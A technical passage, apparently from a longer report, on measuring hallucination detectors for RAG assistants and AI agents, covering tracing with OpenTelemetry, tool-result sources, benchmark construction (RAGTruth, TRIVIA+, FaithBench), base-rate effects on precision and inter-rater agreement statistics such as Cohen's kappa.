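An application can evaluate each answer before showing it and withhold those that fail, or it can show every answer at once and score some of them later.

Blocking an answer until it passes a check makes users wait longer. Chat applications usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose the first words appear after half a second and the model finishes after six. A check of the whole answer can't start until the model finishes. At the speeds Vectara measured in 2024, the user would see nothing for 6.6 seconds with HHEM-2.1 and for up to 41 seconds with the Ragas toolkit and GPT-4. Newer judges may be faster, but users would still have to wait for the whole answer to be written. A classifier could instead check each sentence before the application displays it, but if a sentence failed, the application would have to stop partway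 through the answer, after the user had already seen the earlier sentences.

False alarms also do more harm when the evaluator blocks answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 40 of them unfaithful, the detector would withhold 176, of which 144 were faithful. For each withheld answer, the application has to ask the model to try again, show the passages without an answer, pass the question to a person, or do something similar. A bank may accept this for questions about loan terms, but a warning next to the answer is probably a better choice for an internal search tool.

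Scoring answers afterwards causes no delay, and a company can choose how many to score. At the price Yu and colleagues paid for RT4CHART, checking a random 5% of a million answers would cost about $520 instead of $10,400. But a 5% sample would contain only about two of the 40 unfaithful answers in the example, and users would already have seen them. Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, such as an outdated page that keeps appearing in answers, but it protects very few users. It can also estimate how often answers are unfaithful, though the detector's errors distort the estimate.

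Companies can combine the two approaches by running a cheap classifier on every answer and a judge on the doubtful ones. At the prices given earlier, running MiniCheck-FT5 on a million answers and RT4CHART on the 100,000 with the worst scores would cost about $1,225, roughly an eighth of the cost of judging every answer. This would still miss errors that the classifier scores well.

Tracing software can decide whether to keep a record at the start of a model step, before the answer exists, so it can't favour long or suspicious answers. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for this decision, including the model, its provider and the server's address. If the software discards a trace at that point, an evaluator can't score it later, even after a customer complains. The conventions offer a way around this by specifying that a company's own code for storing messages elsewhere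 should run for every request, whether or not the software keeps the trace.

### When the source is a series of tool results

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database query or a weather service, and use the results to decide what to do next. The source material for its answer may not include any retrieved documents. In an example from OpenTelemetry's conventions, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model calls a tool named get_weather, which returns "rainy, 57°F", and reports that weather to the user. The answer is faithful, but only the tool result supports it, so an evaluator set up to read retrieved documents would find none and might reject the answer.

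OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for a tool's name, the arguments the model gave it and the result. The arguments and result, like the text of prompts, aren't recorded by default. Applications often run tools in their own code, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to record those calls themselves. If they forget, the trace won't include the source.

When an agent uses several tools, the evaluator must combine their results. Suppose a customer asks how long they can return an order. One tool gives the order's dispatch date, 28 November, and another gives the policy, which allows returns for 30 days after delivery. The agent answers that the customer has until 28 December. That date appears in neither result, so a check that compares the claim with one result at a time will flag it. A check that rejects any number missing from the source will flag it too, but would also have flagged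 the right date. To find the actual mistake, the evaluator has to detect that the agent counted from dispatch instead of delivery.

Calling a tool with the wrong arguments is similar to a retrieval failure, because the agent gets the wrong data. If a customer asks about order 4417 and the agent looks up order 4471, its answer can be faithful to the result and still describe someone else's order. The error appears in the arguments, which a faithfulness evaluator may not check.

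Agents also make claims about what they have done. "I have cancelled your subscription" is true only if the agent called the cancellation tool and the call succeeded. An evaluator can't verify this from passages of text alone, because it needs a record of the call and its outcome. Tool results can go out of date during a task. If one call reports 12 items in stock and a later call reports 9, an answer of 12 has support in the trace but is no longer right. A judge needs the order of the calls and an instruction to use the latest result.

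Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* checks an agent's most recent turn against the conversation history. This suits tasks in which facts come from many steps, but the evaluator may accept the agent's earlier errors as evidence. If an agent invents a delivery date in its first reply and repeats it in its third, the evaluator could treat the first reply as support for the third. A stricter evaluator would accept only tool results and the user's messages as sources.

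The tools a model calls often return structured data with short codes, such as "st: 3" for a shipped order. Arize advises giving its evaluator readable text instead of raw data. This requires code to translate "3" into "shipped", and a mistake in that code would make faithful answers look unfaithful. The alternative is a detector trained on structured data, such as either of the two LettuceDetect models from July 2026.

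### How many teams can measure quality

In October, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Of these, 62% said they frequently use agents to work out why their systems failed, and 56% said they can't measure the quality of the agents' output. Although 85% consider it important to see when a model invents an answer, only 58% say they can reliably catch it. If the 56% and the 58% both refer to all respondents, at least 14% said they can reliably catch invented answers but can't measure quality.

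Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, sponsored the survey. It has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the kind of product the survey describes as missing. Earlier in the year, *Splunk Observability Update (Q1 2026)* (Li, 2026) announced the company's new tools for monitoring the quality and cost of AI agents. The respondents also assessed themselves, and nobody tested whether the 58% really catch hallucinations.

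The 56% figure is about agents that diagnose outages, so it is only indirect evidence about RAG assistants, which answer from documents. Engineers can often test a diagnosis by checking whether the repair works, but a customer who gets a wrong answer about a return policy may never report it. Measuring quality could therefore be harder for RAG assistants than for the agents in the survey.

Cost may be part of the reason for the gap. Dubie (2026), in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability*, reports from the same research that 57% of organisations spend more on monitoring than on the infrastructure they monitor. Recording full prompts, passages and tool results adds to the cost of monitoring, but without them an evaluator has no source to check an answer against.

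## How well do detectors catch the errors that models really make?

Some of the labelled test sets for detectors contain natural hallucinations, which a model produced while trying to answer properly. Others contain induced ones, which someone planted by editing a correct answer or by asking a model for a wrong one. Induced errors don't need to be labelled separately, but they may differ from the errors a company will meet. For example, a model told to get the Vantaa plant wrong might write that it makes aircraft engines, while a model trying to be accurate might make a subtler error, such as writing "about 250 people".

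### How researchers build test sets

RAGTruth is the best-known collection of natural errors in RAG answers. Niu and colleagues had six models respond to 989 questions with three web passages each, 1,033 sets of data about local businesses and 943 news articles. Two people independently marked the unsupported words in every response, and a third reviewed the responses where their marks differed considerably. The annotators also sorted each marked span by type (conflict or baseless information) and by whether the error was evident or subtle. The test set has 2,700 responses to 450 inputs, with 150 inputs for each task. Across the whole corpus, 69% of the business descriptions contain an error, compared with 29% of the answers to questions.

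HaluEval, from 2023, relies on induced errors. Its question-answering part has 20,000 answers, half of which GPT-3.5 wrote when asked for wrong answers. The passages are short, with a median length of 321 characters. Nobody had to search the answers for mistakes to label them, but some labels may be wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a model may fail to hallucinate when told to, and that an answer meant to be correct may contain a natural error.

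The test part of LLM-AggreFact has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that RAGTruth supplies 16,371 claims, while WiCE, a set of statements from Wikipedia, supplies only 358. The leaderboard calculates balanced accuracy on each dataset and gives all eleven equal weight, so one WiCE claim counts as much as about 46 RAGTruth claims. The share of unsupported claims ranges from 8% in RAGTruth to 77% in REVEAL, a set of reasoning steps. The share of unfaithful whole responses in RAGTruth is much higher, at 43%, because one unsupported claim makes a whole response unfaithful.

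### Natural errors in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, built a newer set of natural errors called TRIVIA+ and presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. It has 3,224 answers to questions from five existing collections, which cover trivia, web searches, Wikipedia, COVID-19 research and reasoning about paragraphs. Three models wrote the answers: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model from 2024 that Amazon's lawyers did not allow them to name. The median source has 2,800 characters, about as many as the longest source in RAGTruth's question-answering part, and the longest has 94,000.

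For about a third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. Three annotators labelled each remaining sentence, after the researchers had removed the least reliable annotators. If the source contradicts or doesn't mention what even one sentence says, the whole answer counts as unfaithful.

About 35% of the answers are unfaithful, but this is not an estimate of how often the models hallucinate, because Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared very few words with a reference answer. They did this to get more errors within their budget. To check whether it made the errors easier to detect, they compared answers with almost no overlap to answers with slightly more, and the detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05. Both groups fall below the overlap cutoff,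 however, so the comparison is little help in judging how well detectors catch errors in answers that closely follow the reference wording.

They then tested several detectors on TRIVIA+ and older sets. The fine-tuned detector is Mistral 7B, trained separately on each set's training examples. The judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to reason step by step and then give one of two verdicts. SelfCheckGPT compares each answer with three extra answers. The last row shows the result of flagging every answer.

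| Detector | HaluEval: F1 | AUROC | RAGTruth questions: F1 | AUROC | TRIVIA+: F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.663 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.617 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.906 | 0.346 | 0.586 | 0.675 | 0.795 |
| Flags everything | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

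The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on induced errors and much worse on natural ones. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports a similar gap for detectors that read a model's activations, with an AUC of essentially 1.0 on HaluEval and about 0.83 on RAGTruth. When Chen and colleagues plotted the answers by their wording and meaning, HaluEval's induced errors were separate from the correct answers, while natural errors were mixed in with the faithful answers.

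The judge did about equally well on RAGTruth and HaluEval by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of wrong answers. Its F1 was also lower on RAGTruth, but F1 falls as that share falls, and less than a fifth of these RAGTruth answers are wrong, compared with half of HaluEval's. Induced errors therefore seem especially easy for detectors trained on similar errors, but not for all detectors.

F1 also makes TRIVIA+ look easier than it is. The fine-tuned detector has almost the same F1 on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, and the judge has a higher F1 on TRIVIA+, but both have a lower AUROC on TRIVIA+. The F1 scores of the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT are also somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on the test answers.

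Changing the prompt barely helped the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.692 with a prompt that included three examples it had misjudged, and 0.670 with a prompt from Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so these scores are a poor guide to what a judge can do now.

### Do long sources make errors harder to find?

On TRIVIA+, every detector's F1 was lower for sources longer than 5,000 characters. Chen and colleagues conclude that long sources make detection harder. But their longest sources also have the smallest share of unfaithful answers, which lowers F1 even if a detector works equally well at every length. To estimate this effect, the "expected" columns below show the F1 each detector would have at each length if only that share changed and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same as on TRIVIA+ as a whole.

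| Source length in characters | Unfaithful answers | Judge's F1 | Expected | Fine-tuned detector's F1 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1,000 | 40.0% | 0.712 | 0.73 | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 36.6% | 0.722 | 0.71 | 0.702 | 0.68 |
| over 5,000 | 27.8% | 0.621 | 0.64 | 0.504 | 0.61 |

The judge's F1 fell by 0.09 from the shortest sources to the longest, about what the change in base rate alone would cause. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell by 0.22, more than twice the drop expected from the base rate. That detector was trained on fewer long sources, because Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of the examples out of its training. The estimate of the base rate's effect is rough, since the base rates describe all 3,224 answers and the detectors ran on only 645 of them.

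Long sources can also make a detector run out of memory. ReDeEP, which examines how much attention a model gives each part of the source, could not process 14% of the TRIVIA+ test answers with a 7-billion-parameter model and 22% with a 13-billion-parameter one, even on a graphics card with 95 gigabytes of memory.

Hobbs and Hinson report balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate. On LLM-AggreFact, a commercial model that they call Reader A scored 80.2% on documents of under 200 words and 74.7% on documents of 800 words or more. The short and long documents come from different datasets, so some of this drop may be due to differences in content. Together, the two studies suggest that longer documents reduce accuracy, but by less than the F1 scores on TRIVIA+ imply.

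### From 48% precision to 18%

A company can use the judge's results on RAGTruth to estimate how the same detector would perform on its own traffic. Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.482, a recall of 0.856 and an accuracy of 0.806. They don't report the base rate, b, or the specificity, but both can be calculated from these three numbers.

1. The judge catches 0.856b of all answers and misses 0.144b.
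2. With a precision of 0.482, there are 0.518 / 0.482 = 1.075 false alarms for every error caught. False alarms therefore make up 1.075 × 0.856b = 0.920b of all answers.
3. An accuracy of 0.806 means that 0.194 of the verdicts are wrong. Wrong verdicts are either misses or false alarms, so 0.144b + 0.920b = 0.194, and b = 0.182.
4. False alarms are then 0.920 × 0.182 = 0.168 of all answers. Faithful answers are 0.818 of the total, so the judge flags 0.168 / 0.818 = 20.5% of them. Its specificity is 0.795.

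The average of 0.856 and 0.795 is 0.825. This matches the AUROC that Chen and colleagues report because AUROC equals balanced accuracy for a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

A base rate of 18% is high for a good answering model. GPT-4, the most reliable of the six models in RAGTruth, made errors in 48 of its 989 answers to questions, or about 5%. The table shows how the judge would classify 1,000 answers at each rate if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

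| | Base rate of 18.2% | Base rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers | 182 | 50 |
| Caught | 156 | 43 |
| Missed | 26 | 7 |
| Faithful answers wrongly flagged | 168 | 195 |
| Precision | 48% | 18% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

At the lower rate, more than four out of five alarms are false. The fine-tuned detector would do better because it wrongly flags only about 9% of faithful answers, but its precision would still drop from 64% to about 30%. Switching to a more reliable answering model therefore makes an unchanged detector's alarms less trustworthy. The real drop could be larger because a better model may make subtler errors, and Niu and colleagues found that detectors caught subtle errors less often than evident ones.

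### Judges from late 2026

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October on 2,675 RAGTruth responses from all three tasks, 35% of them unfaithful. It compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with decision models, which choose among fixed verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. The last two columns are calculated from the reported error rates.

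| Judge | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision at 35% unfaithful | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 64% | 15% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 75% | 22% |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 92% | 53% |

The three have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but they would make very different errors in live use. If 50 of 1,000 answers were unfaithful, GPT-6 Sol would miss 3 and raise 274 false alarms, while Perplexity Decider would miss 16 and raise 30. A bank with staff to review every flagged answer might prefer GPT-6 Sol, but a company that shows warnings to its users would probably prefer Perplexity Decider.

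GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy is almost the same as the 82.5% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached, but this doesn't prove that judges have stopped improving. Claude was tested only on answers to questions and could reason before its verdict, while GPT-6 Sol had to give its verdict without an explanation. Some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms may also be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Still, recent models aren't always good judges, since GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues included among the decision models, reached only 64.0%.

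The best result, 84.6%, came from having Perplexity Decider judge every response and passing those where its confidence was lowest to a second decision model. The share to pass on was chosen using the same responses that were tested, but choosing it on separate responses lowered the result by at most half a point. GPT-6 Sol would be less suited to selecting which responses to pass on, because across five kinds of error it gave a confidence of at least 90% for 69% of its wrong verdicts.

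Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4% in 2024. By mid-November 2026, the best average on the leaderboard was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max, a Bespoke Labs decision model. Decision models held the top five places. GauntletScore, which combines the verdicts of three models, also scored 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell it, put the uncertainty in that score at about one point either way, so they treat the two systems as equal. A leading general-purpose model that they don't name scored 79.6% by itself on a sample of 2,992 claims.

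These averages hide large differences between datasets. The leading systems score 87% to 91% on the RAGTruth part, but only 59% to 61% on ExpertQA, where guessing would give 50%. In a set of summaries of CNN articles, 57 are unsupported, most because of a single wrong detail among correct ones. Reader A caught 21 of them, and GauntletScore, which checks one sentence at a time, caught 33.

### Training on the benchmark's own data

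A benchmark's training and test sets usually have the same answering models, topics and labelling rules. A detector trained on the training set can learn patterns unrelated to whether the source supports an answer. These patterns raise its score on the test set but don't help it on other data.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a regularity in RAGTruth. They wrote a rule that labels every business description a hallucination and every other response faithful, without reading any of them. On the test responses of Llama 2 7B, their results imply these counts:

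| Task | Unfaithful | Faithful | The rule's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | all unfaithful |
| Answers to questions | 52 | 98 | all faithful |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 | all faithful |

The rule catches 123 of 226 unfaithful responses and wrongly flags 27 of 224 faithful ones, which gives it an AUC of 0.71. SAPLMA, the probe that reads a model's activations, scored 0.70 on the same responses, and two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.73 and 0.75. Within single tasks, where the rule is no help, one version of ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64. A detector can easily learn the rule because the business data is in JSON format, and a simple probe identified from the activations, without error, whether a prompt contained JSON.

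The same weakness affects tests of judges. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported that a prompted GPT-4 Turbo found every unfaithful business description, with a precision of 64.3% and an F1 of 78.3%. But flagging every business description in the corpus would give a precision of 68.6%, so GPT-4 Turbo probably flagged nearly everything. On answers to questions, where fewer responses are wrong, its F1 was 45.6%. A pooled score combines results from both kinds of task.

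Detectors trained on a benchmark also learn its labelling rules, which a company may not share. For example, RAGTruth counts it as a hallucination when a response says a restaurant has no WiFi but the WiFi field is empty. A classifier trained on RAGTruth will have seen many such cases, while a judge needs the rule in its prompt. Niu and colleagues included the rule in their prompt, but their fine-tuned Llama 2 13B still had an F1 of 78.7% over all tasks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4 Turbo. The LettuceDetect models were also trained on RAGTruth. These scores are valid for answers like RAGTruth's, but a company's own answers may be quite different.

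Detectors differ in how much their scores drop on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained four kinds of activation-based detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55, about as good as guessing. The experiment did not include classifiers that compare the text of an answer with its source, which may transfer better.

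Tuning only a few settings causes much less inflation. Hobbs and Hinson trained no model, but they chose GauntletScore's rules and thresholds using LLM-AggreFact's development data. GauntletScore scored 80.1% on the claims they had used for tuning and 79.3% on fresh ones. They also acknowledge that the test labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

### Results on unfamiliar data

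*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors on 6,500 examples from many existing datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and entailment between short texts. Half of the examples are hallucinated. The table gives accuracy on all examples and on three of the datasets: RTE (short texts), PubMedQA (medical questions) and GovReport (summaries of government reports).

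| Detector | All | RTE | PubMedQA | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 82% | 90% | 62% | 60% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 81% | 97% | 57% | 51% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 81% | 75% | 93% | 94% |
| Ragas | 79% | 87% | 59% | 70% |
| Azure Groundedness | 78% | 85% | 60% | 50% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 75% | 68% | 67% | 92% |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 73% | 82% | 54% | 88% |

The three best detectors are within two points of each other overall, but Lynx beats MiniCheck by 43 points on GovReport. Emery and colleagues suspect that some detectors did well on certain datasets because those datasets were in their training data. This could explain Lynx's 26-point lead over the next best detector on PubMedQA, though the table can't prove it.

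On long summaries, Quotient Detections and MiniCheck caught nearly every hallucinated summary but also flagged a large share of the faithful ones. The paper offers a different explanation here, that these two detectors check one sentence at a time and lose the connections between sentences, while Lynx and HHEM read the whole text. But the two sentence-based detectors also fail a whole summary if they reject one sentence, and that rule could be enough to produce these results.

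Emery and colleagues made HalluMix's hallucinated summaries by pairing a document with the summary of a different document. A detector can spot such a mismatch from the topic alone, so Lynx's 94% doesn't show that it would notice one wrong figure in an otherwise accurate summary. They added ten irrelevant passages to every faithful example but none to the hallucinated ones, to avoid accidentally adding support for the hallucinations. This penalises detectors that get confused by irrelevant text. Their company, Quotient AI, sells the detector that ranked first.

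*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of a detector that fails on new data. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogues, had an F1, weighted by class size, of between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of human-labelled dialogue responses from the Begin benchmark. It scored 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.53 on its questions, about the same as guessing. Since Critic failed even on new dialogues, the type of task can't be the only reason for its failures.

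The "mirage" in the subtitle comes from two older metrics that seemed to agree with people on two of the Begin sets because they labelled every response a hallucination and most of the responses in those sets were hallucinated. The study also had 37 language models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, write new answers for the metrics to score. On several metrics, scores did not improve steadily as the models got larger.

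Kulkarni and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge, which performed better on unfamiliar data than Critic did. It scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on Begin, 0.74 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.66 on HaluEval's questions. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B was almost never wrong on the same kind of induced error as in those questions, but it had been trained on HaluEval's own examples.

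## How often do detectors disagree on the same answers?

Two detectors with the same accuracy can give opposite verdicts on many answers, because they make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each judge 80% of faithful answers and 80% of unfaithful answers correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree on 68% of the answers and disagree on 32%.

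| | Detector B flags | Detector B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A flags | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Detector A passes | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is hard to interpret alone, because two detectors that flipped coins would agree on half of the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark for models that process audio, gives the formula:

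> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each detector still flagged the same share of answers but chose them at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Two detectors that were each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.64.

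Real detectors probably don't make independent errors, because some answers are harder than others and many detectors were trained on the same data. If the two 80% detectors were never wrong about the same answer, they would agree on 60 of the 100 answers. If they made exactly the same errors, they would agree on all 100 and be wrong about 20 of them, so high agreement doesn't prove that detectors are accurate.

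### Kappa when most answers are faithful

Kappa also depends on the base rate. If only 5% of the answers are unfaithful, the same two detectors still agree on 68% of them all, but each now flags 23%. The agreement expected by chance rises to 0.23² + 0.77² = 0.65, and kappa drops from 0.36 to 0.10.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) gives a real example, though it concerns a different kind of faithfulness, namely whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint in its prompt. Two classifiers agreed on 82.3% of cases with one type of hint and 70.7% with another, but the kappas were almost identical, at 0.35 and 0.36. Over all 10,276 cases, agreement was 73.1% and kappa was 0.28. One classifier called about 83% of the cases faithful and the other about 70%. Much of the disagreement was therefore a difference in strictness, since these figures imply that only the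 more lenient classifier accepted roughly three quarters of the disputed cases.

In two of the experiments in *ragR*, human annotators rated every answer fully relevant to its question. Kappa is then 0 by definition, even though the judge gave exactly the same rating as the annotators for at least 80% of the answers. For faithfulness, the judge agreed with the annotators on 90% to 93% of items. *ragR* also reports AC1, a statistic less sensitive to unequal classes, at 0.885 to 0.926. Values so close to the raw agreement suggest that nearly all the labels were the same. If so, a judge that always answered "supported" would also have scored well.

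Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works with more than two raters and with rating scales, has the same weakness. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), people rated the faithfulness of answers from a working RAG system at 4.78 out of 5 on average, and alpha was 0.01. *The Coverage Illusion* attributes the low alpha to the lack of variation in the ratings, but overstates the point by arguing that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0. Raters who agreed on every answer would get an alpha of 1 if the ratings varied at all. The 0.01 suggests that different raters mostly gave their few low ratings to different answers, and low-rated answers are the ones a company wants to find.

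### Two judges from 2025

Continuous scores need another measure of agreement, such as how often two judges' scores fall within a set distance of each other. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same 80 answers, and their scores were within 0.10 of each other on 66% of them. On the rest, the scores differed by more, and the two judges would reach different verdicts if the threshold lay between their scores.

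The judges also ranked the answers differently. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.38. If there were no ties, the judges would have put 69% of pairs of answers in the same order. Two human experts in the same study scored 50 answers and were within 0.2 of each other on 96% of them. This is a looser standard of agreement, and the answers were different, so the comparison with the judges is only suggestive.

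Agreement was higher when two language models only had to choose the better answer in each of 123 pairs, with a kappa of 0.79. However, the ranking of 12 RAG setups based on these choices had a correlation of −0.36 with the ranking from Ragas scores. With so few setups, the negative correlation could be due to chance, but the two rankings clearly didn't match, even though the models largely agreed with each other.

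### Summaries chosen because detectors disagreed

*FaithBench* focuses on answers that detectors disagree about. Vectara, which sells the HHEM classifiers, led the work with researchers from several universities. They built the dataset in five steps.

1. They took passages from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, which dozens of models had already summarised. Some passages are traps. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and then an album called *Hourglass* by James Taylor, and GPT-4o's summary put the song on the album.
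2. They kept the summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B.
3. They ran five detectors on these summaries: the classifiers True-NLI, TrueTeacher and HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges.
4. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. The set includes all ten, so up to three summaries per passage were not in dispute.
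5. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the errors. Two or three people labelled each summary.

Removing passages with stray captions, advertisements and other faults left 75 passages and 750 summaries. The first version, from October 2024, had 66 passages and 660 summaries.

The annotators used four labels instead of two. The last column shows how the labels might apply to statements about the Vantaa plant.

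| Label | Meaning | Example from *FaithBench* | Vantaa example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The source supports it. | | "opened in 2011" |
| Benign | The source doesn't state it, but it is true or reasonable. | "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden" | "in Finland" |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is an error. | a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" | "about 250 people" |
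| Unwanted | It contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither inferable nor true. | the belief that the Earth was flat becomes a fact | "opened in 2001" |

*FaithBench* gives each summary the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it. To score detectors, it counts benign summaries as faithful and questionable ones as unfaithful. The Vantaa answer would therefore count as unfaithful because of "about 250", but would have counted as faithful if "Finland" were the only problem.

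Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted labels alone. It was 0.679 with benign as a third class, and 0.582 with questionable as the third class and benign counted as consistent. The annotators reached these values only after discussing their disagreements. When they worked independently, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases.

No detector did well against these labels. Balanced accuracy ranged from 44.9% to 57.7% in the first version of *FaithBench* and from 48.7% to 62.3% in the published one, which added several detectors.

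| Detector | Helped select the summaries? | First version, 2024 | Published version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas with GPT-4o | no | | 62.3% |
| o1-mini as judge | no | | 61.2% |
| TruLens with GPT-4o | no | | 61.1% |
| o3-mini as judge | no | | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | yes | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | no | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| HHEM-2.1 | no | 55.7% | 55.3% |
| MiniCheck-DeBERTa-large | no | 55.0% | 55.2% |
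| TrueTeacher | yes | 54.2% | 52.9% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | yes | 51.4% | 52.0% |
| True-NLI | yes | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| HHEM-1 | no | 49.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | yes | 44.9% | |

Most of the errors were misses, in which a detector passed an unwanted summary as consistent. Misses made up over 70% of the errors for nine of 13 detectors. The MiniCheck models raised relatively more false alarms, which made up 24% to 30% of their errors.

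The two highest-scoring toolkits, Ragas and TruLens, did no better than guessing when *FaithBench* scored their verdicts on single sentences (50.0% and 50.1%). Both check claims instead of sentences, and *FaithBench* counted any sentence they hadn't checked as consistent. A toolkit may therefore correctly flag a summary without identifying the sentence at fault.

### Why scores near 50% were likely

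When two detectors disagree about an answer, exactly one is right. Their average accuracy on disputed answers is therefore 50%, no matter what the correct labels are or how accurate the detectors are on other answers. The same is true when a larger group of detectors splits evenly.

If three of five detectors flag a summary and two pass it, either 60% or 40% of them are right. On a set containing only such summaries, the detectors' average accuracy must therefore be between 40% and 60%, and so must their average balanced accuracy.

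Suppose five detectors are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They split three to two on 25.6% of answers, and the majority is right on 80% of those. Their average accuracy on these disputed answers is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. If four-to-one splits also count as disputed, the average is 70%. Detectors can therefore score low on disputed answers and still do much better on the answers they ordinarily check.

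In the first version of *FaithBench*, the five detectors used to select the summaries averaged 51.5%. The selection effect doesn't apply directly to detectors that weren't used to choose the summaries. If errors were truly independent, a sixth detector that scores 80% overall would still score 80% on the disputed answers. But the seven other detectors in that version averaged only 53.7%. Four of them were close relatives of the selecting detectors, such as other versions of HHEM and GPT-4, and probably shared their weaknesses. The other three were MiniCheck models, which scored between 50.5% and 55.0%. It therefore seems that either these summaries are hard for detectors in general, or people and detectors apply different standards to them.

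### Scoring only the clear cases

Tamber and colleagues later scored detectors on the same 750 summaries but left out the 84 benign and 67 questionable ones. With the same prompt, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose from 56.2% to 62.5%. Part of the increase may come from a change in how annotators' labels were combined. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that a majority of its annotators supported, while in the original scoring one annotator's label could decide.

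Clearer labels helped other detectors much less. HHEM-2.1-Open went from 52.0% to 52.6%, and TrueTeacher from 52.9% to 53.3%. Unclear cases therefore can't be the main reason these two classifiers scored low. Both classifiers and GPT-4o had helped select the summaries, which Tamber and colleagues warn may lower their scores.

Tamber and colleagues also showed that a judge can do much better on these summaries when given labelled examples. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 63.3% with the prompt GPT-4o had used, but 84.0% when it was also given the nine other summaries of the same passage with their human labels. The judge may have learned from the examples how strict the annotators were, or which errors several models made about that passage. A company rarely has nine labelled answers to the same question, so 84.0% is not a realistic estimate for live use.

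### Tests by companies that sell detectors

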